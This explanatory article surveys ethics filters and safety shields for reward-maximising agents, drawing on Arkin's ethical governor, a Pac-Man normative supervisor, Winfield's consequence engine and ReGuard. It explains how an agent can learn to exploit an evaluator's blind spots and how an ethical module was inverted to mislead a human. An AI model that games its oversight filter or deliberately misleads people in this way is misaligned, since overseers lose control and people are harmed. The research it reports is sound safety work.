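# Ethics filters for reward-maximising agents

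## What is an ethics filter on a reward-maximising agent?

An ethics filter is a component that checks each action an artificial agent proposes and blocks or replaces those it classifies as morally unacceptable. The agent's only goal is still to maximise its total numerical reward, and adding the filter doesn't change how that reward is calculated. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with how autonomous systems can behave ethically, have built such filters from hand-written rules, trained classifiers, simulations and language models. An early example is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for armed military robots.

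### An agent paid by the parcel

Most reward-maximising agents are built with reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a number after each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring high numbers. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) uses a simple example in which a robot must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge from the north bank of a river to the south bank.

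The *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here just the robot's position. The *actions* are steps left, right, up and down. The *reward* is +1 on reaching the delivery point and 0 at every other step. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

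The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Dargasz suggests 0.99. A delivery on the tenth step then yields a return of 0.99⁹, about 0.914, and one on the fourteenth yields 0.99¹³, about 0.878. The task is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in the field, once we also specify the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next and the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

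To choose well, the robot needs to know what an action is worth beyond the next step. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the robot can expect after taking action a in state s and following its policy from there. Q-learning, a common method, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects them after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

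Here s′ is the state in which the robot landed and η is a small learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Over many trips, these corrections spread the value of the delivery backwards along the route, so a step onto the near end of the bridge gets a high Q-value because of the +1 on the other side. The trained robot takes whichever action has the highest Q-value.

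Dargasz's scenario also includes people on the bridge. A collision can push a person into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. Suppose that going straight ahead pushes someone in and delivers the parcel on the tenth step, while pacing back and forth until the bridge clears delivers it on the fourteenth. The Q-values are 0.914 and 0.878, so the robot goes straight ahead. The fall does not affect these values because the reward has no term for it. If the state records only the robot's own position, the learner also cannot tell an empty bridge from a crowded one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the general problem that an agent has no incentive to reduce effects unrelated to its main objective, even irreversible ones.

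A reward function can also reward harmful actions directly. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues labelled every morally significant event in 25 text adventure games, working through more than 400,000 lines of source code. On the routes expert players take, 17.2% of the actions that earn reward were immoral. For example, a player scores for gruesomely killing a lizard but gets nothing for helping an old man.

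Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained agents only to score points in ten text games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels each choice for deception, killing, power-seeking and similar conduct. The agents averaged 29.7 points, compared with 12.0 for an agent that chose at random, and committed 62% more ethical violations than the random agent. Some of the extra violations may come simply from getting further in the games. Hendrycks and colleagues make this point about their own games, where an agent may have to do more harm to progress.

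### From proposal to executed action

An ethics filter breaks the direct link between what the agent chooses and what happens. At each step the agent reads the state and proposes an action. The evaluator, the part of the filter that makes the moral judgement, examines that action in that state. If the verdict is favourable, the proposed action goes through unchanged; otherwise the filter substitutes a fallback action. With g for the evaluator's verdict and f for the fallback, the executed action is

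$$a^{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } g(s,a) = 1 \\ f(s) & \text{if } g(s,a) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The world then responds to the executed action with a new state and a reward, and the loop starts again.

On the bridge, the robot proposes a step south into a cell where someone is standing. The evaluator classes this as a push, so the filter sends the robot one cell north instead. The person isn't pushed into the water, the reward is 0, and the robot proposes to go south again because its Q-values haven't changed. This repeats until the person moves, and if they never do, the robot never delivers the parcel. The choice of fallback action therefore matters nearly as much as the evaluator's verdict.

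Engineers in safe reinforcement learning call such a device a shield. Dargasz distinguishes the *post-shield*, which checks an action after the agent has chosen it, from the *pre-shield*, which removes impermissible actions beforehand so that the agent chooses from the rest. In a variant of the post-shield, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield allows the highest-ranked safe one. This keeps more of the agent's competence than a fixed default does, because a robot whose first choice is blocked can still take a safe second choice, such as a sidestep that makes progress. The usual aim is to interfere as little as possible. *Follow the STARs* (2025) gives the strict version, in which a shield intervenes if and only if the system would otherwise be certain to violate its specification.

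### Four places where ethics can enter

Filtering each action is one of several ways to bring ethics into a reward-maximising agent. The others differ in what they change and when they act, and only one changes the reward function.

| Where ethics enters | What it alters | When it acts | Reward function as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The number the agent receives | During training | No |
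| Penalty during training | The Q-values by which the agent picks actions | During training | Yes |
| Gate on each action | The action that reaches the world | After training, or during it too | Yes |
| Reweighting | The probability of each action | After training | Yes |

Changing the reward function is the most common approach. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists 22 papers that do this and 8 that modify the policy, the next largest group. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik) reconstructs the reasoning behind changing the reward, which is that moral good and evil are further goals for a user to specify, so a reward can express them like any other goal.

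One of Dargasz's versions of the bridge task does this with a reward of −1 for pushing someone into the water and +1 when everyone is rescued. If the push comes on the fifth step, it lowers the direct route's discounted return by 0.99⁴ (about 0.961), from 0.914 to −0.047, and waiting becomes the better choice. But harm and deliveries count toward the same total, so enough deliveries can outweigh a push. The direct route would stay ahead if the penalty were below about 0.037, or if the penalty stayed at 1 and the reward for a delivery rose from 1 to 27.

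Designers therefore spend much effort on the exchange rate. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) uses a survival game in which the unethical action earns more, for instance killing harmless animals for food when the agent could farm instead. Each violation costs a fixed 10 points. Good conduct earns no bonus, so the agent has no second stream of reward to exploit. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) includes the opposite arrangement as a baseline, a weighted bonus for an agent that defends a simulated computer network:

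$$r = \tilde r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{align}}$$

The researchers chose a bonus because the events that matter for alignment are rare in training. They had to normalise and clip the task reward before adding the bonus. An earlier proposal, *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017), drew the extra reward from data on human behaviour.

A penalty during training leaves the reward alone and marks down suspect actions instead. Mujtaba and colleagues compare their method with an earlier "artificial conscience" of this type:

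$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,h(s,a) > \tau\,]$$

A classifier gives each action a harm score h, and the filter subtracts λ from the Q-value of any action that scores above the threshold τ. If this deduction applies only when the agent chooses an action, and stays out of the learning update, it lowers the value of the flagged action without changing the values of earlier steps. A negative reward, by contrast, enters the return, so it also lowers the value of the earlier steps that lead to the harm. A robot penalised this way for harm on a crowded bridge can learn to avoid the bridge at busy times.

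Reweighting comes after training. Mujtaba and colleagues turn the finished agent's Q-values into probabilities, do the same with the scores of their ethical classifiers (averaged over attributes such as killing or deception), and mix the two:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{ethics}}(a)$$

At α = 0 the agent acts as trained, and at α = 1 the classifiers alone determine its actions. Suppose the robot would push with probability 0.9 and the classifiers assign the push a probability of 0.05. At α = 0.5, the combined probability is 0.475. Even if the classifiers assigned the push zero, the combined probability would fall only to 0.45, whereas a gate based on the same classification would reduce it to zero. Reweighting therefore allows the balance between reward and restraint to be adjusted, but when α is below 1 it cannot fully block an action the agent would otherwise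 take.

Some designs fall between these types. In a Pac-Man experiment that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, researchers trained one policy on the game's score, which awards 200 points for eating a frightened ghost, and another on demonstrations in which Pac-Man leaves ghosts alone. A third component chooses which policy plays at each moment. This design also leaves the score unchanged, but it switches between whole policies rather than inspecting proposed actions.

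### The case for a separate layer

Filters are attractive largely because developers can add one to an existing agent without retraining it. Retraining is slow even for small systems. Mujtaba and colleagues, for example, limited their study to ten games partly because each agent needed several hours of training per game.

Designers can also change the filter without retraining the agent. *Follow the STARs* notes that methods which build a specification into the learning process have to run again whenever the objectives, environment or rewards change, while a shield treats the policy as a black box. A city that decides its delivery robots must also give way to dogs could edit the evaluator without changing any Q-values. A filter can be made harmful just as easily. In the reweighting scheme of Mujtaba and colleagues, a single setting determines whether the classifiers steer the agent away from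 an attribute or towards it, and they show that the scheme can reverse an agent's earlier ethical training.

Another advantage is that the evaluator can be reused, though the evidence for this is thinner. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers learned from one set of games and then steered agents in others. But all of those games share a format and a labelling scheme, so the result is weak evidence that an evaluator would transfer from text adventures to a robot on a bridge.

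A separate evaluator is also easier to inspect. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield depends only on the specification, an abstraction of the environment and the behaviour it monitors, so an auditor can check it without understanding how the agent learned. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that a reinforcement learner can offer no justification for a decision except that it maximised the reward. If a filter is made of explicit rules, an auditor can at least see which rule caused each block, whereas a neural classifier provides much less explanation. Any filter needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* identifies this need as the main drawback of shielding.

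That model may be easier to get if, as Leike and colleagues assume, for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. An evaluator could then be simpler than the agent it checks. But they use this assumption to argue for learning a model of the user's judgement and making it the reward, so that the agent has no undesired incentives for a filter to restrain. The assumption also concerns outcomes, while a filter has to judge an action before its outcome is known. It is easy to predict a push one step ahead, but harder to predict harm that arrives twenty steps later.

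### Two doubts

A filter leaves the agent's reward formula unchanged, but it changes what the agent's proposals lead to. Once the filter replaces every push with a step back, proposing a push no longer leads to a delivery on the tenth step, so the return from proposing it drops. A learning agent cannot distinguish this from a change in how the world works, and we can model it as one, using a filtered MDP. Whether the same reward in this altered task still amounts to the same objective needs an argument.

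The other doubt is whether the filter still works when the agent can gain from its errors. An evaluator can miss a harmful action or block an acceptable one. Mujtaba and colleagues' classifiers had an average recall of 89.6%, which means they missed roughly one harmful choice in ten. An agent trained behind the filter can learn to exploit such misses, whereas a frozen agent, whose training ended before the filter was added, cannot shift its policy towards them. Each time the filter misses a push, the parcel arrives four steps sooner, and the Q-learning update raises the value of the actions that led up to it. If the evaluator tends to overlook people at dusk, and the robot's state includes the time of day, then crossing at dusk will come to have the higher Q-value, even though the robot's training includes no explicit information about the filter.

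## How does a filter decide which actions to block?

The four kinds of evaluator use rules, simulations, trained classifiers or language models, and they differ in what information they need and which harms they miss.

### Checking a military robot against the laws of war

Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor in 2009 with funding from the US Army. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner) describes it as a bolt-on component between a robot's control system and its actuators, the parts that carry out its actions. The robot was not a reward-maximising agent. In an interview with Weng (2017), *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, Arkin said his group kept machine learning out of the military system because it feared that a robot would start to generalise its targets in the field. But the governor does the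 same job as a filter on a trained agent. It receives a proposed use of lethal force and either allows or suppresses it.

The check begins with evidence. One module converts sensor readings, mission data and the proposed action into logical statements, such as that the target is inside the designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. It recomputes these statements every time the robot proposes to fire. Another module retrieves the constraints in force. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission, while the rules of engagement for a particular mission sit in short-term memory. Each constraint pairs a plain description with a logical condition. The one that protects cultural property has the condition

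$$\text{TargetDiscriminated} \wedge \text{TargetNearCulturalLandmark}$$

where "discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough confidence.

The governor tests the prohibitions first and suppresses the attack if the condition of any one of them is true. If none is true, it tests the obligations and lets the robot fire only if at least one of them requires the attack.

If an attack passes both tests, the software searches for the least harmful way to carry it out. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release position that would destroy the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. It then compares the lowest estimate with a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military necessity. A human assigns the level. At level 2, for instance, the table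 allows low collateral damage but not medium. If the lowest estimate exceeds the limit, the software tries a weaker weapon, and if no weapon remains, the governor suppresses the attack.

The group demonstrated this on a simulated drone whose controller proposed to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the condition above was true and the governor suppressed the attack. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy, and a mission rule required the drone to engage it. Some release positions for a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital. The search found a position that spared both buildings but could kill the people in the taxi. The governor authorised it because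 the mission's necessity level was 2.

The demonstration used hypothetical weapon statistics and a hypothetical damage table, so it shows that the logic runs as designed but does not estimate how often the governor would be wrong. The taxi example also shows that a favourable verdict means the attack complies with the encoded rules, including their limit on how many bystanders may be harmed.

The most serious errors would come from the evidence. If the robot mistakes a civilian for a combatant, every later step follows correctly from a false statement. Arkin and colleagues assume accurate target discrimination but concede that the technology of the time could not achieve it in most situations. The rules are also deliberately incomplete. Arkin told Weng that his group never tried to encode all the laws of war, recommended such systems only for narrow tasks such as clearing a building, and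 did not intend the prototype for use in the field. The group later adapted the governor to home care, using rules from occupational therapy guides for a robot that steps in when a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver start shouting at each other. Perception was again the hard part, because the robot had to recognise when someone was losing their dignity.

### Rules with exceptions

Many norms have exceptions that are awkward to express as a flat list of conditions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives an example from traffic law: drivers must not proceed at a red light, but they may turn right at one if it is safe. Human drivers combine these rules easily, but a machine must be told that turning right counts as proceeding, or it will not connect the permission to the prohibition. It also needs a definition of "safe", such as keeping at least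 a metre from other objects.

Defeasible deontic logic suits norms of this type. "Deontic" means that the logic deals with duties, and "defeasible" means that a conclusion holds only until something stronger overrides it. To establish an obligation, a theorem prover first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions are met. It then checks every rule that supports the opposite conclusion. The obligation holds only if each opposing rule either does not apply or is overridden by a stronger supporting rule. A prohibition is an obligation not to do something, and an explicit permission can cancel a prohibition without creating a new duty.

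In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a filter based on this logic and placed it in the control loop of an agent that had already learned to play Pac-Man. As in the earlier Pac-Man experiment, the reward was the game score, which rises when Pac-Man eats scared ghosts. The norm for this "vegan" version forbade eating ghosts.

At each step, the supervisor receives the positions of the characters and the list of possible moves. Suppose Pac-Man is at column 2, row 3 and a scared ghost is directly north of him at column 2, row 4. A translator writes these facts in the logic, along with rules that connect them to the norm:

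1. A ghost at most one cell from the square north of Pac-Man is "in north range".
2. If a scared ghost is in north range, moving north counts as eating it.
3. Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

The prover derives that Pac-Man must not move north. The same reasoning rules out standing still, because the ghost could move onto his square. The supervisor removes both actions from the list, and the agent takes whichever remaining action has the highest Q-value. The rules are deliberately cautious, because they block both actions even though the ghost might have gone another way.

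Sometimes no compliant move exists, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. It supposes each move in turn to be obligatory and counts how many norms that move would satisfy and how many it would break:

$$\text{score}(a) = \#\text{applied} - \#\text{defeated}$$

A filter can score each move by subtracting the number of norms it breaks from the number it satisfies, so a move that satisfies two norms and breaks one scores 1. The agent then chooses among the moves with the highest score. This method is fast, but it gives every norm the same weight, so a norm against killing counts no more than a norm against trespassing. A designer who writes one prohibition as three separate norms also triples its weight.

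Over 100 games, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate 1.7 of them per game without the supervisor and none with it. Its average score fell from about 1,504 to 1,212, a drop somewhat smaller than the value of the ghosts it had been eating, and its share of wins rose from 87% to 92%. A "vegetarian" version of the norm, which protected only the blue ghost, still let through about one violation in 100 games. Judging by the supervisor's logs, violations happened in situations that the rules did not cover. In one, Pac-Man reaches a power pellet and the blue ghost at the same moment. Because the pellet is what makes ghosts scared, the ghost isn't scared before the move, so rule 2 does not apply and the supervisor allows Pac-Man to eat it. Neufeld and colleagues added a norm against entering four risky spots in the maze. The violations stopped, and the average score fell by about 78 points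 per game.

Compliance hurt performance more in a smaller maze that Neufeld used later. The supervisor again eliminated ghost-eating, but the agent's win rate fell from 68.5% to 46.6% and its average score from 442 to 25. The agent had learned its Q-values without restrictions, so it kept heading into positions where the supervisor removed its best move. Neufeld compares this to a driver who reaches a private road, learns only there that entry is forbidden, and has to turn back. Agents that the supervisor had also penalised for each violation during training planned around the restriction. With the supervisor still in place, they won 86.3% of games and ate about one ghost per thousand games.

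The reasoning engine is replaceable. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a version of the supervisor that uses a different logic system, DLV, on the same game. It is still difficult to write rules that link an abstract norm to everything the agent might do, as the power pellet example showed.

### Simulating what the action would cause

An evaluator can avoid much of that rule-writing by predicting and judging the result of each action. Winfield, Blum and Liu explored this with small wheeled robots in *Towards an ethical robot*. One robot crosses an arena that contains a hole while a second, standing in for a person, heads towards the hole. Before the first robot moves, a "consequence engine" simulates each possible next move in an internal model of the arena and scores the danger from 0 (completely safe) to 10. The scores in one illustration were as follows:

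| Next move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls into the hole |

A filter that checks only the robot's own safety would allow it to go left or stand still. If the filter also checks for danger to the person, the best move is ahead and to the right, because a minor collision keeps the person out of the hole. The general arrangement Alan Winfield described on Robohub is a pre-shield, in which the robot's usual controller makes the final choice.

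In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield justified judging actions by their consequences on the grounds that a simulation can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that follows an ethics of duty or virtue. The normative supervisor has since shown that programmers can encode at least simple duties. Rules require someone to foresee the types of situation in which a norm applies, while simulation requires an accurate model of the world and a number for how bad each outcome is.

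The filter depends on its internal model and on how it scores outcomes, and both can cause trouble. If the model lacks a hole in the person's path, the engine will predict that the person is safe. When the researchers added a second endangered "person", the robot did not consistently save the same one, according to Elektor Magazine. Scoring outcomes by danger gives no reason to prefer either rescue, so small differences in position and timing probably settled it. Winfield (2014) said the robot was not ethical in any formal sense that an ethicist might accept, but thought even minimally ethical robots could be useful.

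### Turning an ethics module around

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, used a later version of this design, called an Ethical Layer, to show how easily someone could misuse it. Two humanoid robots shared an arena with two large floor buttons. One robot played a human who had to choose a button without knowing which was correct, and the other was an assistant that knew. About once a second, the assistant's Ethical Layer evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right button, and pointing to the left or right button.

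For each action, the layer predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's goal from their direction of movement and assumed that they would always go to a button the assistant pointed to. It then scored the predicted outcome for each party j, the human or the assistant, from their final distance d to the wrong button:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d_j-0.25)}}$$

The human's score was about 0.08 when they stood on the wrong button and almost 1 when they were a metre away from it. In the ethical version, an action's value was just the human's score, and the layer took control if the values of the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2. The assistant waved its arms and pointed out the correct button when the human set off towards the wrong one, and did nothing if the human was already going the right way.

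The researchers then changed the single line of code that set the value of an action:

- **Ethical:** the value is the human's score.
- **Competitive:** the value is the assistant's own score. The robot walked to the correct button itself, whatever the human did.
- **Aggressive:** the value is the human's score with a minus sign. The robot pointed to the wrong button when the human was about to choose correctly, and did nothing when they were about to lose.

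The experiment had only three runs of each condition, which is enough to show that the change works. All three versions used the same prediction module. An accurate model of how people respond to advice is as useful for misleading them as for helping them, so improving the module's predictions also makes the inverted version more harmful. Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots authenticate their ethical rules with a secure server, but doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They concluded that preventing such misuse requires regulation.

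Reversed verdicts are more dangerous in the Ethical Layer than in a filter that can only veto. The Ethical Layer generates its own alternatives and can impose one of them, so it could originate harmful acts if its verdicts were reversed. A veto-only filter with the same fault would block acceptable actions and pass harmful ones, but it could not introduce harmful actions that the agent had not proposed.

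### Classifying a description of the action

A trained classifier learns from examples what counts as bad, whereas simulations and hand-written rules need someone to specify it. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. The characters' names serve as labels, so nobody has to annotate the text by hand.

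The input is a sentence about an action, such as "He finished his chores before playing." The output is a pair of numbers, one for how strongly the classifier treats the sentence as normal, acceptable behaviour and one for the opposite. A standard formula converts the pair into a probability:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{e^{L_{\text{norm}}}}{e^{L_{\text{norm}}}+e^{L_{\neg\text{norm}}}}$$

Scores of 1 and −1 give a probability of 0.88 that the action is acceptable. A gate would block any action whose probability falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold blocks more harmful actions but also more acceptable ones. Al Nahian and colleagues instead used the scores to re-rank the agent's options at every step, while the agent kept learning from its ordinary task reward.

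In one text-based test world, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. It can beat up an informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour and talk the robber into surrendering. The violent route is shorter, so an agent that maximises only the task reward is likely to prefer it. The comic contains no superheroes or bank robberies, so this world tests whether the learned norms carry over to new situations. The classifier had reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic and about 84% on two other collections of text.

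A classifier of this type judges a description of an act, and the same act can be described in many ways. On the bridge from the parcel example, "the robot takes a step south" and "the robot pushes a pedestrian into the river" could describe the same movement. To keep their own phrasing from biasing the results, Al Nahian and colleagues recruited 50 people online to write the action descriptions and kept three per action. A deployed filter would need some component to write the description, and if that component left out the pedestrian, the classifier could not catch the push. The training data also limit the classifier, because the norms in *Goofus & Gallant* are those of a Western society at the time the strip appeared.

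### Prompting a language model with principles

A language model can take the principles as part of its input. In the bridge example, the prompt might contain the rule "do not push anyone into the water", the positions of the robot and the pedestrians, and the proposed step south. The model then returns a verdict, with reasons if prompted for them. A designer can change the standard by editing a sentence, whereas changing a classifier's standard usually takes new labelled examples.

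The judgement still depends on predicting what the action will lead to. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested this by prompting five language models to act as safety filters for a simulated car. Each model read a description of the car's position and the obstacles around it, then judged whether the car could stay safe. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, recognised only 2% of the safe actions as safe and flagged 92% of the unsafe ones, so it would have blocked almost everything. Llama-3.1-70B approved 95% of the safe actions but caught only 5% of the unsafe ones, so it would have allowed almost everything.

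These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task required spatial prediction more than moral judgement, so the result is weak evidence about how well a current model would apply ethical principles. It does show that a clearly stated goal of avoiding collisions is not enough when the model cannot tell which actions cause them.

### What replaces a blocked action

The normative supervisor and Winfield's robots replace a blocked action with the agent's next-best permitted one. This works only if the agent can rank its alternatives and at least one of them is permitted.

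A fixed fallback is simpler. For example, when the ethical governor suppresses an attack, the drone resumes its mission. Designers can examine a single default in advance, and it needs no cooperation from the agent. However, it has to suit every situation.

The filter can also send the action back for revision. The governor reports which constraint failed to the robot's planning system and to the human operator, so that either can come up with another plan. It can also revise the action itself by searching for a different weapon or release position for the drone to use against the same target. Revision works well when there is time, such as when a drone can circle while its planner looks for an alternative, but not when a car is two seconds from a wall.

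Most filters on language models have a fixed fallback, which is to refuse the request. Refusal is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a language model steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed. A filter that rejects the model's steering command without supplying another will cause the crash by inaction.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Their alternative, called ReGuard, comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to keep systems such as aircraft within safe limits. It learns to detect danger and to escape from it together. The designer first defines failure as a set of outcomes, such as a collision or a shopping bill over budget, and a margin ℓ that measures how far the current state s is from failure. The margin is positive while the system is safe and negative after failure. The value of a situation z, which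 the agent knows only through text, is then

$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

For any policy π, the minimum corresponds to the moment when the system comes closest to failure. The maximum is reached by the policy that keeps the system as far from failure as possible at its worst moment. If V is negative, no policy can prevent failure.

To judge a single proposed action, the filter needs the same quantity for the case in which the agent takes that action first. Leaving out the averaging over uncertain outcomes, it is

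$$Q_{\text{safe}}(z,a) = \min\big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\text{safe}}(z',a')\big\}$$

where s′ and z′ describe the situation after the action. Where ordinary Q-learning adds its two terms, this version takes the smaller, so a hundred safe steps cannot compensate for one collision. If Q_safe is positive, the filter executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest Q_safe, which is the best available attempt at recovery.

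A shopping example shows why looking ahead matters. Suppose an agent has a budget of $50 and a cart with items costing $30, $30, $25 and $5, and it can remove only two items before checkout. Removing the $5 item first lowers the total from $90 to $85, but the agent can then get no lower than $55 with its second removal, so the purchase will go over budget. If it removes a $30 item first, it can remove the other $30 item next and finish at $30. A filter that looks only one step ahead would allow either first move, while Q_safe is negative for removing the $5 item and positive for removing a $30 item.

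Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate Q_safe by reinforcement learning in simulation. The filter is thus a reward-maximising system too, with the safety margin as its reward. They tested it on three tasks: steering a simulated car past obstacles, keeping a shopping cart under a $50 budget with at most five removals, and giving spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver, played by another language model, who might ignore it.

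| Test | Measure | Comparison | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, with the filter steering throughout | Reached the goal safely | 39.5% (GPT-5) | 77.3% |
| Shopping | Finished within budget | 62.5% (same model before training) | 87.5% |
| Advice to an ordinary driver | Reached the goal safely | 44.9% (driver alone) | 64.2% |
| Advice to a driver who heeds only urgent warnings | Reached the goal safely | 26.4% (driver alone) | 41.6% |

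The driving result is the strongest. A version with direct access to the true state of the simulation reached 85.2%, only about eight percentage points higher than the version working from text. The same filter, without retraining, also gave the highest success rates when protecting three different language-model drivers, intervening only when it predicted danger.

A filter that relies on recovery has to intervene while recovery is still possible. For the driving test, Pandya and colleagues trained another monitor, modelled on the LlamaGuard filter, to detect whether the very next action would cause a crash. Used alone, it stopped the simulation before the crash, which gave it the lowest failure rate but no more completed journeys than the unprotected drivers. Pairing it with a recovery policy that drove well by itself hardly helped, because the monitor detected the danger when the car was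 already too close to avoid the obstacle.

The other results need more caution. The shopping test used only eight starting carts, so the improvement from 62.5% to 87.5% amounts to two carts, and GPT-4o did equally well without special training. In the advice test, the researchers gave the filter the correct steering action, so it only had to choose when to give a warning and how to word it. For the driver who responded only to urgency, it stressed the danger and used capital letters, but that driver still failed on 57.1% of journeys.

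ReGuard also misses many dangerous actions. In the driving test, it flagged only 56% of the actions that its own recovery policy failed to recover from, because it overestimated how well that policy would work. Training requires a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and each trained filter enforces one fixed definition of failure. The margin before failure is easy to measure when it is distance to a wall or dollars under budget, but it is much less clear what the margin would be for a lie or a broken promise.

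## Which moral requirements can a filter enforce?

A filter that can only block actions works well when the designer forbids a type of action outright. The designer then doesn't have to measure how close the agent is to a violation, which is possible for hitting a wall but not for breaking a promise. The filter has more trouble with duties to act, conflicts between norms, repairs after a breach and harm that builds up slowly.

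### Constraints and goals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the philosopher Robert Nozick made respect for individual rights the key standard for judging what a state does. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he distinguished two ways to take rights seriously, and reading questions from the University at Buffalo highlight his phrases for them. A "utilitarianism of rights" treats respect for rights as a goal, so the best action is the one that leaves the fewest violations overall. Nozick instead defended rights as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal.

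Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* illustrates the difference between a goal and a side constraint with a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. If the goal is to minimise innocent deaths, he should kill. On Nozick's view he is forbidden to kill, and he faces no dilemma, because he is not required to stop others from killing. According to *Consequentializing Constraints*, a side constraint forbids an act even when the agent aims to perform as few acts of that type as possible.

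Suppose the parcel robot could push one person off the bridge now and thereby avoid pushing two people ten steps later. If each push carries a penalty of 1, the total discounted penalty is 1 for pushing now and 2 × 0.99¹⁰, about 1.81, for waiting, so a robot with the penalty in its reward pushes now. A gate on actions blocks that push because it checks only whether the proposed action is a push in the current state. It also blocks the two later pushes when the robot proposes them.

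A designer can still build a goal into the filter. Winfield's consequence engine chose a minor collision with a person because it would stop the person from falling into a hole. A filter with a side constraint against collisions would have blocked that move and let the person fall.

### A duty to help

Knoks and Slavkovik borrow a case from the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. The wrong here is failing to help the child. A filter that enforces a rule against pushing would not stop the parcel robot from rolling past someone in the water.

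In deontic logic, an obligation to do something is equivalent to a prohibition on not doing it:

$$\mathbf{O}\,p \leftrightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg p$$

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses this logic and counts doing nothing as an action. A gate could therefore block every action except the rescue. But if the filter's fallback is to stand still, the agent would then commit the wrong the filter is meant to prevent, so the fallback has to be the rescue. A rescue also takes many steps, and the filter has to identify a helpful action at each one. A frozen agent trained only to deliver parcels can't provide this information, so the filter needs its own rescue policy and in effect takes control of the agent.

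A filter with a required action can enforce a narrow duty of this sort if it can detect the emergency, carry out the rescue and recognise when the duty has ended. Open-ended duties are harder to enforce. Knoks and Slavkovik also describe someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. Even if people ought to give something to charity, no single purchase necessarily breaches that duty. A filter that blocked every purchase until the agent donated would be far too strict, but a filter that judges purchases one at a time has no better point at which to intervene.

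Duties to act also create conflicts. If standing still is always possible and never wrong, as in the sheriff's case, a filter made only of prohibitions always leaves the agent an acceptable action. But when a duty to act makes standing still wrong, every option may break a norm.

### When every action breaks a norm

The normative supervisor handles such conflicts by counting the norms each move would satisfy and break. Alcaraz objects that the supervisor evaluates only the current move. A legal move can lead to a position where a violation is unavoidable, and an agent that has learned only about rewards can't anticipate this.

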